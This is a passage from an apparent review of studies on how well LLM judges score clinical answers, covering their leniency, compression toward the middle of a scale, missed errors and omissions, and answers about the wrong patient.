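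In the emergency cases, Claude was too generous on average but had the highest agreement and the highest kappa, so a lenient judge can still discriminate well. On the Grey Matters cases, all three judges had kappas of 0.86 to 0.88, close to the physicians' 0.90. Judges that scored every answer within a narrow band could hardly have reached such values. The comparison with physicians somewhat favors the judges, because Buckley and colleagues compared each judge with a reconciled or average physician score where one was available, which is less noisy than the single physicians' scores used in the last column.

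Smaller open models mostly did worse. Llama-3.1-8B had a kappa of 0.12 on R-IDEA, barely above chance. Even among these models, the ranking depended on the task. Gemma-3-12B equaled GPT-5's 87% agreement on the conference cases but had only 17% on Grey Matters.

### Compression toward the middle

A judge can also avoid both ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) studied this with the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, and had several models score them from a written rubric.

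GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same tendency more strongly.

Some of this is due to the limits of the scale. A grader can only score too high on a drawing that deserves a 0 and too low on one that deserves a 5, so even random errors pull the averages toward the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on scored drawings, which had nearly the same within-one-point agreement (91%). GPT-5 made errors toward the middle on 34.0% of drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. GPT-5 does make more of these errors, but the difference is smaller than its figures alone suggest.

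GPT-5 also had different problems at the two ends of the scale. At the bottom, it gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it, and to only 2 of the 100 that deserved a 1. It underused the 0 but was usually right when it gave one. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved one and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can give extreme scores but tends to avoid them. But if GPT-5 were only underusing the top score, the best drawings would still have received more 5s than the slightly flawed ones. Its 5s evidently did not distinguish the two groups, so stretching the scale afterward would not help.

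Changing the prompt helped only in part. When the researchers added 30 scored drawings as examples, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings that deserved it, up from 22%. The share of correct 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. To test whether medical language made the model cautious, the researchers also removed it from the prompt, but GPT-5 then recognized only 5% of the top drawings.

Scoring a drawing requires vision as well as judgment, so these results may not carry over to written reasoning. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, found a related pattern in text. They had four open models recommend treatment for 16 synthetic patients with type 2 diabetes and then score the recommendations from 0 to 100 on seven questions. Without a rubric, the scores bunched in the upper part of the scale, well short of the maximum.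 The average was between 74 and 78 on every question, and the middle half of the scores fell between 66 and 90.

With a rubric written for the individual patient, the same judges' averages ranged from 27 to 66, and the middle half of the scores was spread 1.7 to 3.7 times as widely. The gap between recommendations written with and without reference documents also grew by a factor of 1.8 to 5.1. Baek and colleagues expected the documents to improve the recommendations, but they did not check the size of the larger gap against physicians' scores. The procedure also changed along with the rubric, from one overall score to a sum over separate elements. Still, the original bunching was not a fixed property of the judges or of the recommendations.

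Telling the judges to be strict rather than lenient lowered scores by only about 2 points, while replacing Qwen-3.5 with Gemma-4 as the judge raised them by 13. Where scores bunch can also depend on the judge. In *CLExEval* (2026), a test of judges on failed clinical answers, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B often gave the maximum score, while Llama-3.1-8B gave many answers middling scores that still counted as a pass.

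### Newer judges

GPT-5.2 scored two AI tools for emergency triage lower than physicians did, and its scores were closer together. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had it score the tools on 40 cases, using the same 1–6 scale as two critical care physicians. The outputs included diagnoses, advice to the patient and a summary for clinicians. The physicians gave the better tool an average of 5.75 and the weaker one 4.63, a gap of 1.12 points. GPT-5.2 put the tools in the same order but gave them 4.54 and 4.24, a gap of 0.30.

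The physicians may have exaggerated the gap, since they gave the better tool nearly perfect scores. But two emergency physicians who reviewed the original scores still put the tools 0.88 points apart. In a separate test on 10,030 cases, the better tool assigned the correct urgency level in 57% of cases, compared with 43% for the other.

Within each tool's outputs, GPT-5.2's scores had little relation to the physicians'. The absolute rank correlation averaged about 0.19 across the criteria for both tools, so any negative correlations would have raised the average. The physicians' scores for the better tool varied so little that a low correlation was likely. Their scores for the weaker tool varied more, so agreement was easier to detect. The correlation for that tool was 0.48 for diagnostic accuracy and 0.44 for whether the tool had asked enough questions, but only 0.01 for fluency. Heerschap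 and colleagues ran the judge seven times on every item and used the median, so random variation between runs is unlikely to be the main cause of the low correlations.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) also found that LLM judges were lenient, though how lenient depended on which clinician they were compared with. Four judges decided whether answers handled uncertainty appropriately when the question left out important information. On 50 answers, all four accepted more than the stricter clinician, and three accepted more than the clinicians' consensus. The difference was less clear against the most lenient clinician.

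Bunching at the top is therefore only one of several results, and a judge's leniency on one task doesn't reliably predict its leniency on another. Compression is more likely to be general, since it appears with both severe and lenient judges and persists in a newer model, but the high kappas on Grey Matters show that it is not inevitable. For written clinical reasoning, the evidence is weaker than the number of scored reports suggests, because the largest set, the 3,040 reports in AI Consilium, has no physician scores for comparison.

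## Do judges notice faulty reasoning behind a fluent explanation?

Judges often miss faulty reasoning behind a fluent explanation, though results vary. One judge passed every answer that medical experts had failed, while others caught most errors. Some researchers test judges by counting how many expert-failed answers they pass. Others insert an error into an answer and check whether the judge's score falls. In both kinds of study, whether a judge catches an error depends heavily on the type of error.

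### Answers that experts had failed

*CLExEval* used 40 case reports of rare diagnoses. Clinicians prepared five versions of each: the full text, the text without the name of the diagnosis, and three versions with progressively fewer clues. GPT-4o-mini, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical one, worked through all 200 versions. Both models wrote out their thinking and then a final response.

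Four raters, working in pairs, scored the outputs on seven dimensions:

- precision of the diagnosis
- differential reasoning, or how well the output weighs alternative diagnoses
- use of evidence from the case
- depth of justification
- completeness without overload
- clinical soundness
- clarity of communication

Each dimension had a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Two raters scoring 400 outputs on seven dimensions makes 5,600 scores.

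When the cases contained fewer clues, GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses got much worse but its writing hardly did. It named the correct diagnosis in 95.0% of the full cases, though their text still contained the name. With the fewest clues, it named the correct diagnosis in 32.5% of cases, and the raters scored its communication at 0.881 and its diagnostic precision at 0.453.

The researchers then collected 142 failures, all with an expert score of 0.25 or less, and had four judges score them. The prompt contained the case, the rubric, the complete output and the correct diagnosis. The approval rate is the share of these failures that a judge scored at 0.75 or higher, which is at least half the scale above the expert score.

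| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Passed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |

### Checking the diagnosis but not the argument

GPT-4o-mini caught wrong diagnoses far more often than faulty differential reasoning. It passed 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failed differential reasoning. If each failure is counted under only one dimension, the published percentages are consistent with 33 failures of differential reasoning, of which it passed 32.

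The prompt may explain some of this contrast. It included the correct diagnosis, so a judge could check a diagnosis by comparing two names. It did not include a reference differential, so the judge had to rely on its own medical knowledge to check the differential reasoning. But the DeepSeek judge had the same prompt and passed only 33.3% of the failed differential reasoning, which suggests that a judge could detect many of these failures without further help.

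GPT-4o-mini's leniency here probably doesn't come from favoring its own work. The experts gave GPT-4o-mini's differential reasoning an average score of 0.876 and HuatuoGPT's 0.552, so most of the failed reasoning was probably HuatuoGPT's. HuatuoGPT did score its own outputs 0.096 higher than the other judges did, but it also passed all the failed reasoning it scored, so that gap may just be general leniency.

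Automated judges could miss even a wrong diagnosis. One patient had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach that is present from birth. HuatuoGPT's thinking mentioned findings that pointed to the stomach outlet, but its final response was duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along, in the first part of the small intestine. The experts scored the diagnosis 0, while the automated judges scored it 1 even though their prompt contained the correct diagnosis.

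The researchers attribute this to the confident, well-organized explanation. Another possibility is that the judges gave credit for the right clues in the thinking section. The correct diagnosis appeared there in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's 86 diagnostic failures and in 44.0% of HuatuoGPT's 100. A judge that reads the whole output can find the expected words and overlook that the model gave a different final answer.

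### What the approval rates leave open

*CLExEval* tested the judges only on failures and doesn't report how often they wrongly reject good answers. The lower approval rates in the table could therefore reflect harsh grading as well as an ability to tell good answers from bad. A judge that rejected every answer would have an approval rate of zero but would be useless. HuatuoGPT's result is easier to interpret. With a pass mark of 0.75, its verdicts could not separate good answers from failures, because no judge can pass more than 100% of good answers.

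Three of the judges have only 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so current models may do much better. Two of the four raters were licensed physicians, and the other two were senior clinical interns with four and a half years of medical education. The four raters agreed closely, with an ICC of 0.80.

The experiment also compares bad reasoning with acceptable reasoning. None of the 142 failures tests whether judges can tell mediocre reasoning from excellent reasoning, which would mean separating a 0.50 or 0.75 from a 1 on the experiment's scale.

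### Expected information and errors elsewhere

A judge can also credit an answer for containing the right information and overlook errors around it, a pattern found in both *CLExEval* and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026). The latter compared judges with human annotators on open-ended exam questions. The annotators tended to reject an answer with an important error, even if the error was in a redundant passage, while the judges tended to accept the answer as long as it contained the expected information. The judges could also be too strict, rejecting answers that suited the question but did not match the answer key.

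In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) also found errors in both directions. Seven models answered 25 questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of rare disorders of the lymphatic vessels. Three specialists scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. GPT-4's answers scored highest, averaging 4.77, so the researchers used them as references and had six judges score the other 150.

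GPT-4 was also the best judge. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.758 with the specialists', compared with 0.506 to 0.608 for the four open models. The answers varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, but GPT-4 clearly did tell better answers from worse ones. Its averages for the six models ranged from 2.52 to 3.68, slightly wider than the specialists' range of 2.64 to 3.53. Gemma 3 gave five of the six models averages between 3.76 and 4.00.

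Zhao and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the specialists. GPT-4 gave high scores to well-structured answers that contained important errors, for example about how a disease arises or whether it is hereditary, and low scores to answers whose message was acceptable but whose wording was cautious or clumsy. These cases are illustrative, so they don't show how common either mistake was. Length does not seem to explain the high scores, because its correlation with the judges' scores was at most 0.162, about the same as its correlation with the specialists' scores (0.167).

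### Inserting one error into an answer

Answers by different models differ in style and length as well as content, so researchers can isolate the effect of an error by adding it to a copy of an answer and scoring both versions. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *When Rubrics Fail*. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, and another model inserted a single error of one of 13 types. A program checked that the rest of the answer was intact, and a third model checked that the error could plausibly affect care.

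Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

GPT-4.1 then graded both versions against the HealthBench criteria, one criterion at a time. The scores tied in 57.7% of pairs, the original scored higher in 31.1%, and the faulty version scored higher in 11.2%. An inserted error should rarely improve an answer, so noise probably explains many of the pairs where the faulty version scored higher, and may explain some where the original did. The AUC, which here compares each original only with its own faulty copy, was 0.599. It was 0.544 on LiveMedBench, which uses online clinical cases, and 0.516 on HealthBench Professional, where 89.2% of pairs tied.

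The next table gives the HealthBench results for 12 of the error types. The remaining type, failure to ask for more information, had only six pairs.

| Inserted error | Original scores higher | Tie | Faulty version scores higher | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 0.85 |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 0.77 |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 0.76 |
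| Needless urgency | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 0.68 |
| Omission of a critical step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 0.62 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 0.59 |
| Overgeneralization | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 0.55 |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 0.54 |
| Overconfidence | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 0.54 |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 0.52 |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 0.52 |
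| Fabricated evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 0.52 |

Even serious errors could result in a tie. The reviewers agreed that the dosage and threshold errors they saw could change a patient's care, yet these were among the errors that affected scores least.

These ties are partly due to the checklist, because a response loses points only for what the criteria mention. When Farrow and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 grade HealthBench pairs, ties were again the most common result. When they added a criterion for each type of error, detection rose to 90.6% for fabricated evidence and 61.8% for wrong treatment, but the judge also flagged real studies as fabricated.

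Errors may also be harder to detect in good answers than in poor ones. In a version of the experiment where a different model inserted the errors, the AUC was 0.608 for answers by o3, whose average HealthBench score was 0.61, and 0.664 for answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, which averaged 0.19. The two models' answers also differed in other ways, so quality may not explain the gap in AUC.

### Finding the faulty step

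Overall scores may hide a judge's ability to find errors, so some researchers have judges check the reasoning step by step. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 6,500 pairs of sound and faulty reasoning chains from medical questions, and physicians reviewed them. The faulty chains contain 14 types of error, including circular arguments, contradictions, invented findings and dismissed alternatives. A faulty chain can still reach the right answer. One example reaches the correct diagnosis even though its later steps rely on an invented blood test result.

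The main measure averages two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognizing sound ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest among 20 prompted models, at 75.4%. It found 79.0% of the faulty steps, but the two figures imply that it also flagged about a quarter of the sound steps in the same chains as faulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 41.5% of the faulty steps.

The nine leading models in *MedPRMBench* did best on chains in which a step wrongly dismissed alternative diagnoses, averaging 74.6%. In *CLExEval*, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini passed nearly all the failed differential reasoning. The *MedPRMBench* models were mostly newer and had to label every step, and either difference could explain the better result. Many chains also contained several errors, so the 74.6% does not measure this error type alone.

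A high detection rate can also come from flagging almost everything. QwQ-32B found 85.7% of the faulty steps but accepted only 15.9% of the sound ones. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with German letters to cancer patients. Across six open models and several prompts, the judges found between 13% and 90% of the clinically harmful errors. The judge that found 90% also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts.

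### When a judge notices but does not object

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested whether an AI system's written reasoning affects how well a judge catches the system's errors. The systems performed tasks in simulated health records, such as looking up laboratory results and ordering drugs. Ghafouri inserted one error into each of 416 copies of correct runs and had six open models judge the correct and faulty versions separately. Discrimination here is the share of faulty versions a judge flagged minus the share of correct versions it flagged, so a judge that flags everything gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1.

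Judges who saw only the final answer flagged 56% of correct runs and flagged faulty runs no more often. When they saw the full record of the run, including the system's reasoning, their discrimination between correct and faulty runs averaged 0.75, but the reasoning itself did not help. For one type of error, in which the system misreported a value from the record, adding the reasoning to the prompt lowered discrimination by 0.18, to 0.45.

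Ghafouri also read 40 explanations from judges that had declared a run safe. In nine of them, the judge identified a contradiction between the reported value and the patient's record but still declared the run safe. The experiment concerns actions in a record system, not diagnostic arguments, but a judge could similarly point out a weakness in an argument and then give it full marks.

### Mild flaws

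None of these experiments measures how much a score falls when clinical reasoning goes from excellent to mediocre. *MedPRMBench* grades its errors by severity, but 97.3% of the faulty chains are in the two most severe of its four grades. Zheng and colleagues also tested a subset of 700 chains with low severity scores and unchanged answers. Eight of the nine leading models did worse on this subset than on the full set, and the average fall across models was 1.5 points. But only 174 chains in the full test set have one of the two milder grades, so at least 526 of the 700 "low-severity" chains contain errors graded as major or critical.

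In Ghafouri's experiment, fixed rules that no clinician reviewed assigned each error to one of four levels of potential harm. Discrimination was 0.16 higher for the most harmful errors than for the other three levels combined. But only 12 errors were in the most harmful level, and nine of them were wrong doses, which most of the judges caught easily.

In the experiment by Farrow and colleagues, overconfidence is probably the closest match to a mild flaw. It changes how certain an answer sounds but not necessarily what the patient should do, and the clinical reviewers often disagreed about whether it mattered. The judge gave the overconfident version the same score as the original in 72.6% of pairs, and its AUC of 0.54 was not clearly different from guessing.

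## Do judges notice what is missing or does not fit the patient?

Judges often overlook both missing content and poor fit with the patient, though the evidence is firmer for missing content. A judge can report many gaps and still not score complete answers above incomplete ones. On fit, two judges with the same rubric and cases disagreed over whether an answer about the wrong patient deserved any credit. The mediocre answer in the knee-replacement case has both flaws, since it never weighs the alternatives to embolism and doses enoxaparin without accounting for the man's kidney function.

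### Incomplete answers to patients

DeLucia and colleagues ran a detailed test of whether judges notice omissions. Their three judges were Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training. Each judge used three rubrics:

- a three-point scale, on which 1 means the answer leaves out something of great clinical significance, 2 something of little significance, and 3 nothing
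- a five-point scale based on how much harm the omission could cause
- a checklist for the individual question, with each item either met or not met

The answers came from two datasets, MedExpert and HealthBench. MedExpert has 540 answers by five models to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed what each answer left out and rated how serious each omission was. An answer counted as incomplete if any omission was worse than mild, and 34% were incomplete. The HealthBench subset has 1,281 single questions from laypeople, each with an answer and a list of physicians' criteria for completeness. These answers counted as incomplete if they met fewer than 75% of the criteria, and 77% were incomplete.

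On MedExpert, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, which is hardly better than guessing. The judges' scores had much the same distribution whether the clinician had found no omission or a life-threatening one. On HealthBench, the AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, and the best result came from GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale. OpenBioLLM's medical training gave it no advantage over Llama.

These ranges leave out the checklist results on HealthBench, where the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues exclude them as circular because the judges applied the same criteria that produced the labels. On MedExpert, where the judges had to write the checklist themselves, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51.

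The judges were too weak to narrow down which answers a clinician has to read. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all the answers, which is no better than choosing answers at random.

### More flags, same ordering

DeLucia and colleagues also tried longer prompts for the three-point and five-point scales. They included graded examples, told the judge to search actively for missing information, and had it reason in a set order: identify the medical problem, list what a doctor would consider, name what the answer omitted, then judge how much the omissions matter. The table shows the effect on HealthBench.

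| Judge and scale | F1, short prompt | F1, with examples | AUC, short prompt | AUC, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three-point | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Llama, five-point | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| OpenBioLLM, three-point | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| OpenBioLLM, five-point | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three-point | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

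F1 rose in every row, often steeply, while the AUC changed much less and fell for GPT-5 Mini. F1 depends on a cut-off, here any score below 4 on the five-point scale, and a harsher judge gives more answers of both kinds a score below 4.

Llama's results on the five-point scale follow this pattern. Its published precision and recall imply that, with the short prompt, it flagged 27% of the incomplete answers and about 9% of the complete ones. With the longer prompt, it flagged 68% of the incomplete answers and about 47% of the complete ones. F1 still rose because most of the answers were incomplete. A program that flagged every answer would score an F1 of 0.87 on this dataset, higher than any result in the table.

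Llama on the three-point scale is an exception. Its AUC rose by 0.10 with the longer prompt, contrary to DeLucia and colleagues' statement that the AUC stayed flat in all cases. With the short prompt, Llama gave almost no answer a 1, the only score that counted as incomplete, and its 2s and 3s hardly separated the answers either (AUC 0.53). With the longer prompt, it gave a 1 to 47% of the incomplete answers and about 28% of the complete ones. But the new AUC of 0.63 is no better than Llama had already achieved on the five-point scale without examples, so the longer prompt seems to have corrected Llama's limited use of the three-point scale.

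### Do the judge and the clinician mean the same gap?

A judge can correctly give a verdict of "incomplete" but identify the wrong omission. DeLucia and colleagues took 8,725 cases in which the judge and the clinician both chose "incomplete" and had GPT-5 Mini compare their reasons. The judge named all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in 24.6% of cases, some of them in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%. The judge was not penalized for raising additional concerns, so the comparison was lenient.

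The clinician criticized one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy for not warning that a weight could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged missing guidance on when to stop exercising and on conditions, such as preeclampsia, that make lifting unsafe. Those omissions matter too, and the clinician may not have listed everything that was missing. But a program that revised the answer using the judge's feedback would still leave out the warning the clinician wanted.

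When the judge passed an answer that the clinician had labeled incomplete, it showed no sign of noticing the problem in 49% to 77% of cases, depending on the rubric and prompt. In other such misses, the judge noticed the gap but thought it minor, or accepted a general "consult your doctor" in place of a specific warning. On the three-point scale, the longer prompt cut the share of misses in which the judge showed no sign of noticing the omission from 77.0% to 49.9%, while the share in which it noticed the omission but underrated it rose by 27.3 percentage points. These are shares of the misses that remained under each prompt, so they don't show that the same answers moved from one group to the other. They do suggest that searching harder for omissions does not make a judge better at recognizing which ones matter.

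Judges also made the opposite error, calling an answer incomplete when the clinician did not. In 50% to 81% of these cases, the judge objected to a gap that the clinician's assessment treated as inessential. GPT-5 Mini, itself one of the three judges, sorted all the judges' reasons. The researchers wrote examples to guide it but do not report checking its sorting against a larger sample sorted by people.

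*OmitEHR* (2026) gives similar evidence from hospital records. Two clinicians reviewed the ten omissions that a GPT-5 Mini system ranked highest in each of 25 machine-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 33.2% of them meaningful, and both did so for only 6.8%. For a detector trained on clinicians' past choices, the figures were 56.4% and 28.4%. The two systems performed about equally well on the top-ranked omission alone, so the GPT-5 Mini system fell behind on the lower-ranked ones. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, as both confirmed only 17 of the 83 GPT-5 Mini flags that at least one of them confirmed.

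### How good are the labels?

A low AUC can also come from faulty labels, because even a perfect judge would seem to make mistakes when the answer key is wrong. The HealthBench labels need particular caution because physicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided which of them each answer met. More than three-quarters of the answers also count as incomplete under the 75% rule, even though HealthBench supplies them as "ideal". The rule may be stricter than a physician's overall verdict.

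Most MedExpert labels come from a single clinician per answer, who may have missed things. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) used GPT-5 to search the answers for factual errors that the MedExpert annotators had not marked. Medical experts then reviewed 124 sections on which GPT-5 and the original labels disagreed. They agreed with GPT-5 on 78% of the sections that only GPT-5 had marked wrong. The study defined errors more broadly than MedExpert did, and the experts could read GPT-5's comments before the final decision, which may have swayed them. The result also concerns false statements, not omissions. Still, it makes it likely that some of the judges' apparent false alarms on MedExpert were real gaps that the clinician had overlooked.

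Both datasets consist of answers to patients, which limits what we can learn from them about depth. A safe answer to a pregnant woman with itching has to send her for tests, but it does not need to give the evidence for and against each possible cause. DeLucia and colleagues therefore tested only one part of depth, whether judges notice missing content. They did not test whether judges notice when an answer mentions an alternative diagnosis without weighing it.

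### Removing a fact on purpose

Doubts about labels matter less when researchers create the omission themselves. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, did this with notes from simulated medical consultations. They listed the facts established in each consultation and corrected the note until it contained the important ones. They then removed one fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202 others. The lead author works at Composo, an evaluation company whose commercial judge was among those tested.

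The eight main versions of the judge used the same GPT-family model. They differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it graded each note once or eight times. The measure was the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower than the intact one, with ties counting half. This share ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when facts had been added or altered, but from 0.50 to 0.63 when facts had been removed, although the judge had the full transcript of the consultation.

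Telling the judge to check for completeness helped only a little. With this instruction, the versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the intact notes. Without it, yes-or-no versions flagged about 10% of the notes with a missing fact and 7% to 9% of the intact ones. As in the HealthBench results, most of the change was in how readily the judge objected.

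Serious omissions were somewhat easier to detect. The best of the eight versions reached 0.68 for critical facts, such as a drug allergy, and 0.57 for peripheral ones. It did worst, at 0.53, when the main statement of a fact was gone but the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Arguably a judge should deduct little in that case, since a careful reader could still find the information.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with one of the same prompts, scoring 0.68 for removed facts and 0.96 for added or altered ones. At a cut-off chosen in advance, it flagged 20% of the notes with a missing fact and only 2% of the intact notes, so its flags were informative even though it missed most omissions. The GPT-family judge had used no extended reasoning. When Fox and colleagues allowed it a large amount, its score with one prompt rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs. Newer judges with time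 to reason may therefore notice more than the headline range suggests, but in every such test the judges still detected omissions less well than other errors.

Human reviewers also seem to miss many errors, but they may not miss omissions more often than false statements, as language-model judges do. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, whether omissions or false statements. The task and texts were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

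Gaps are probably harder to find in a diagnostic argument than in a consultation note. A judge can check the note against the transcript, but it has no list of the alternatives that an answer about sudden breathlessness should weigh, unless the prompt includes an expert's reasoning. The closest experiment on arguments comes from outside medicine. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers deleted intermediate steps from sound chains of reasoning and asked judges how complete the chains were, and the judges consistently overestimated their completeness. A judge that made the same error would be too generous to the mediocre answer about the knee-replacement patient, which goes straight from a raised D-dimer to a confirmed embolism.

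### Fifteen answers about the wrong case

The study of blood-vessel devices by Dinc and Ardic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o barely agreed as judges, also included answers that did not fit the patient. Each model being tested answered all 40 patient vignettes in one chat session. Gemini 1.5 Pro mixed up the cases, and 15 of its answers addressed the wrong vignette. Both judges received the full vignette with every answer, so missing patient details in the prompt cannot explain how they scored these answers.

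The rubric had six criteria worth up to 2 points each, for a maximum of 480 over the 40 vignettes. Claude gave Gemini's answers 431 points and GPT-4o gave them 273. The next table breaks these totals down by criterion, each with a maximum of 80.

| Criterion | Claude | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 78 | 42 | 36 |
| Fit between device and anatomy | 79 | 41 | 38 |
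| Recognition of contraindications | 78 | 45 | 33 |
| Quality of reasoning | 78 | 64 | 14 |
| Absence of factual errors | 79 | 44 | 35 |
| Reflection on uncertainty and alternatives | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| Total | 431 | 273 | 158 |

Dinc and Ardic describe two ways to read the rubric. The first gives credit for sophisticated clinical reasoning even if it is about another patient, and Claude's scores mostly fit this reading. The second gives credit only if the answer fits the given case, and GPT-4o's scores are closer to this. Dinc and Ardic consider both readings defensible, because the first measures general expertise and the second measures whether the advice is safe for this patient.

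According to Dinc and Ardic, Claude gave partial credit to answers about the wrong vignette, but its scores are higher than partial credit would allow. If those 15 answers had each earned 1 point out of 2 for anatomical fit, the total could not have exceeded 65, and Claude gave 79. At least 14 of the 15 must therefore have received full marks for matching a device to the anatomy of a patient they did not discuss, which is hard to justify under any reading of "anatomical fit".

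GPT-4o, by contrast, seems to have scored reasoning separately from whether the answer fit the patient. Even if all 25 answers about the right vignette had earned full marks, they would account for only 50 of the 64 points it gave for reasoning. At least 14 points must have gone to answers about the wrong vignette, which according to Dinc and Ardic got close to nothing for guidelines, anatomy and factual accuracy. A rubric with separate criteria is arguably meant to allow this, since an argument can be coherent and still be useless to the patient.

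### Do the two readings explain the scores?

The two readings describe the scores for Gemini better than those for Llama 3.3 70B, which also gave answers that did not match their vignettes. If Claude scored mainly on reasoning and GPT-4o on fit to the patient, GPT-4o should have given Llama lower scores for fit. Its scores were slightly higher, with 48 points for anatomy against Claude's 42, and 53 for contraindications against 46. Claude also gave Llama only 50 points for reasoning, compared with GPT-4o's 70. Dinc and Ardic suggest that GPT-4o scored some of Llama's mismatched answers leniently because they were internally consistent, a behavior they otherwise attribute to Claude.

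The researchers identified the two readings after looking at the scores and present them as a hypothesis for later studies. A direct test would pair the same answer with the right vignette and with the wrong one, and have each judge score both pairings several times. In this study each judge scored every answer only once, so some of the differences in scores could be random.

The overall intraclass correlation of 0.153 is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears. Calculating it requires both judges' scores for every vignette, but the researchers had not kept GPT-4o's individual scores for two of the four models. To chart the differences, they reconstructed those scores from totals, which cannot show how the points were distributed among the 40 vignettes. If they also used the reconstructed scores for the correlation, half of GPT-4o's data in it is unreliable. The totals, and the 158-point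 gap for Gemini, do not depend on the reconstruction.

Dinc and Ardic also state that the judges agreed on two tiers of models, with GPT-4o and Claude at 85% or above and Gemini and Llama at 63% or below. Their results contradict this, since Claude gave Gemini 89%. Both judges did place GPT-4o and Claude above the other two. But Claude scored Gemini only 10 points below its own answers and 161 points above Llama, so it evidently did not group Gemini and Llama in one lower tier.

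The researchers deliberately left out physicians' scores because they were studying disagreement, not accuracy, so we can't tell which of the two judges is right when they differ in ordinary cases. But if an answer is about the wrong patient, giving it full marks for fit is a mistake, whatever a physician might think of the rest.

It is also a much cruder error than a full dose of enoxaparin for a man with failing kidneys. Llama's answer to one of the 40 vignettes contained an error closer to that one. The patient had a bulging artery in the brain and had had a brain hemorrhage three weeks earlier. The usual device requires two drugs that prevent clotting, which are too dangerous so soon after a bleed. Llama missed this, and both judges gave its answer 0 for recognizing contraindications. So Claude could object to advice that was wrong for a particular patient, at least when the rubric had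 a criterion for it, but one case is not enough to tell how reliably it would do so.

### Comparisons with physicians on fit

Few studies compare judges with physicians on how well advice fits the patient, and their results are mixed. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* found that a judge scored ten cases of childhood arthritis more leniently than rheumatologists did. On a scale of 1 to 3, the judge's scores were 0.5 points higher for the appropriateness of treatment and 0.4 points higher for the use of the patient's own input, while scores for factual consistency differed by only 0.1 points. The judge may check facts more carefully than it checks whether a plan suits the patient, but ten cases are too few to establish this, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

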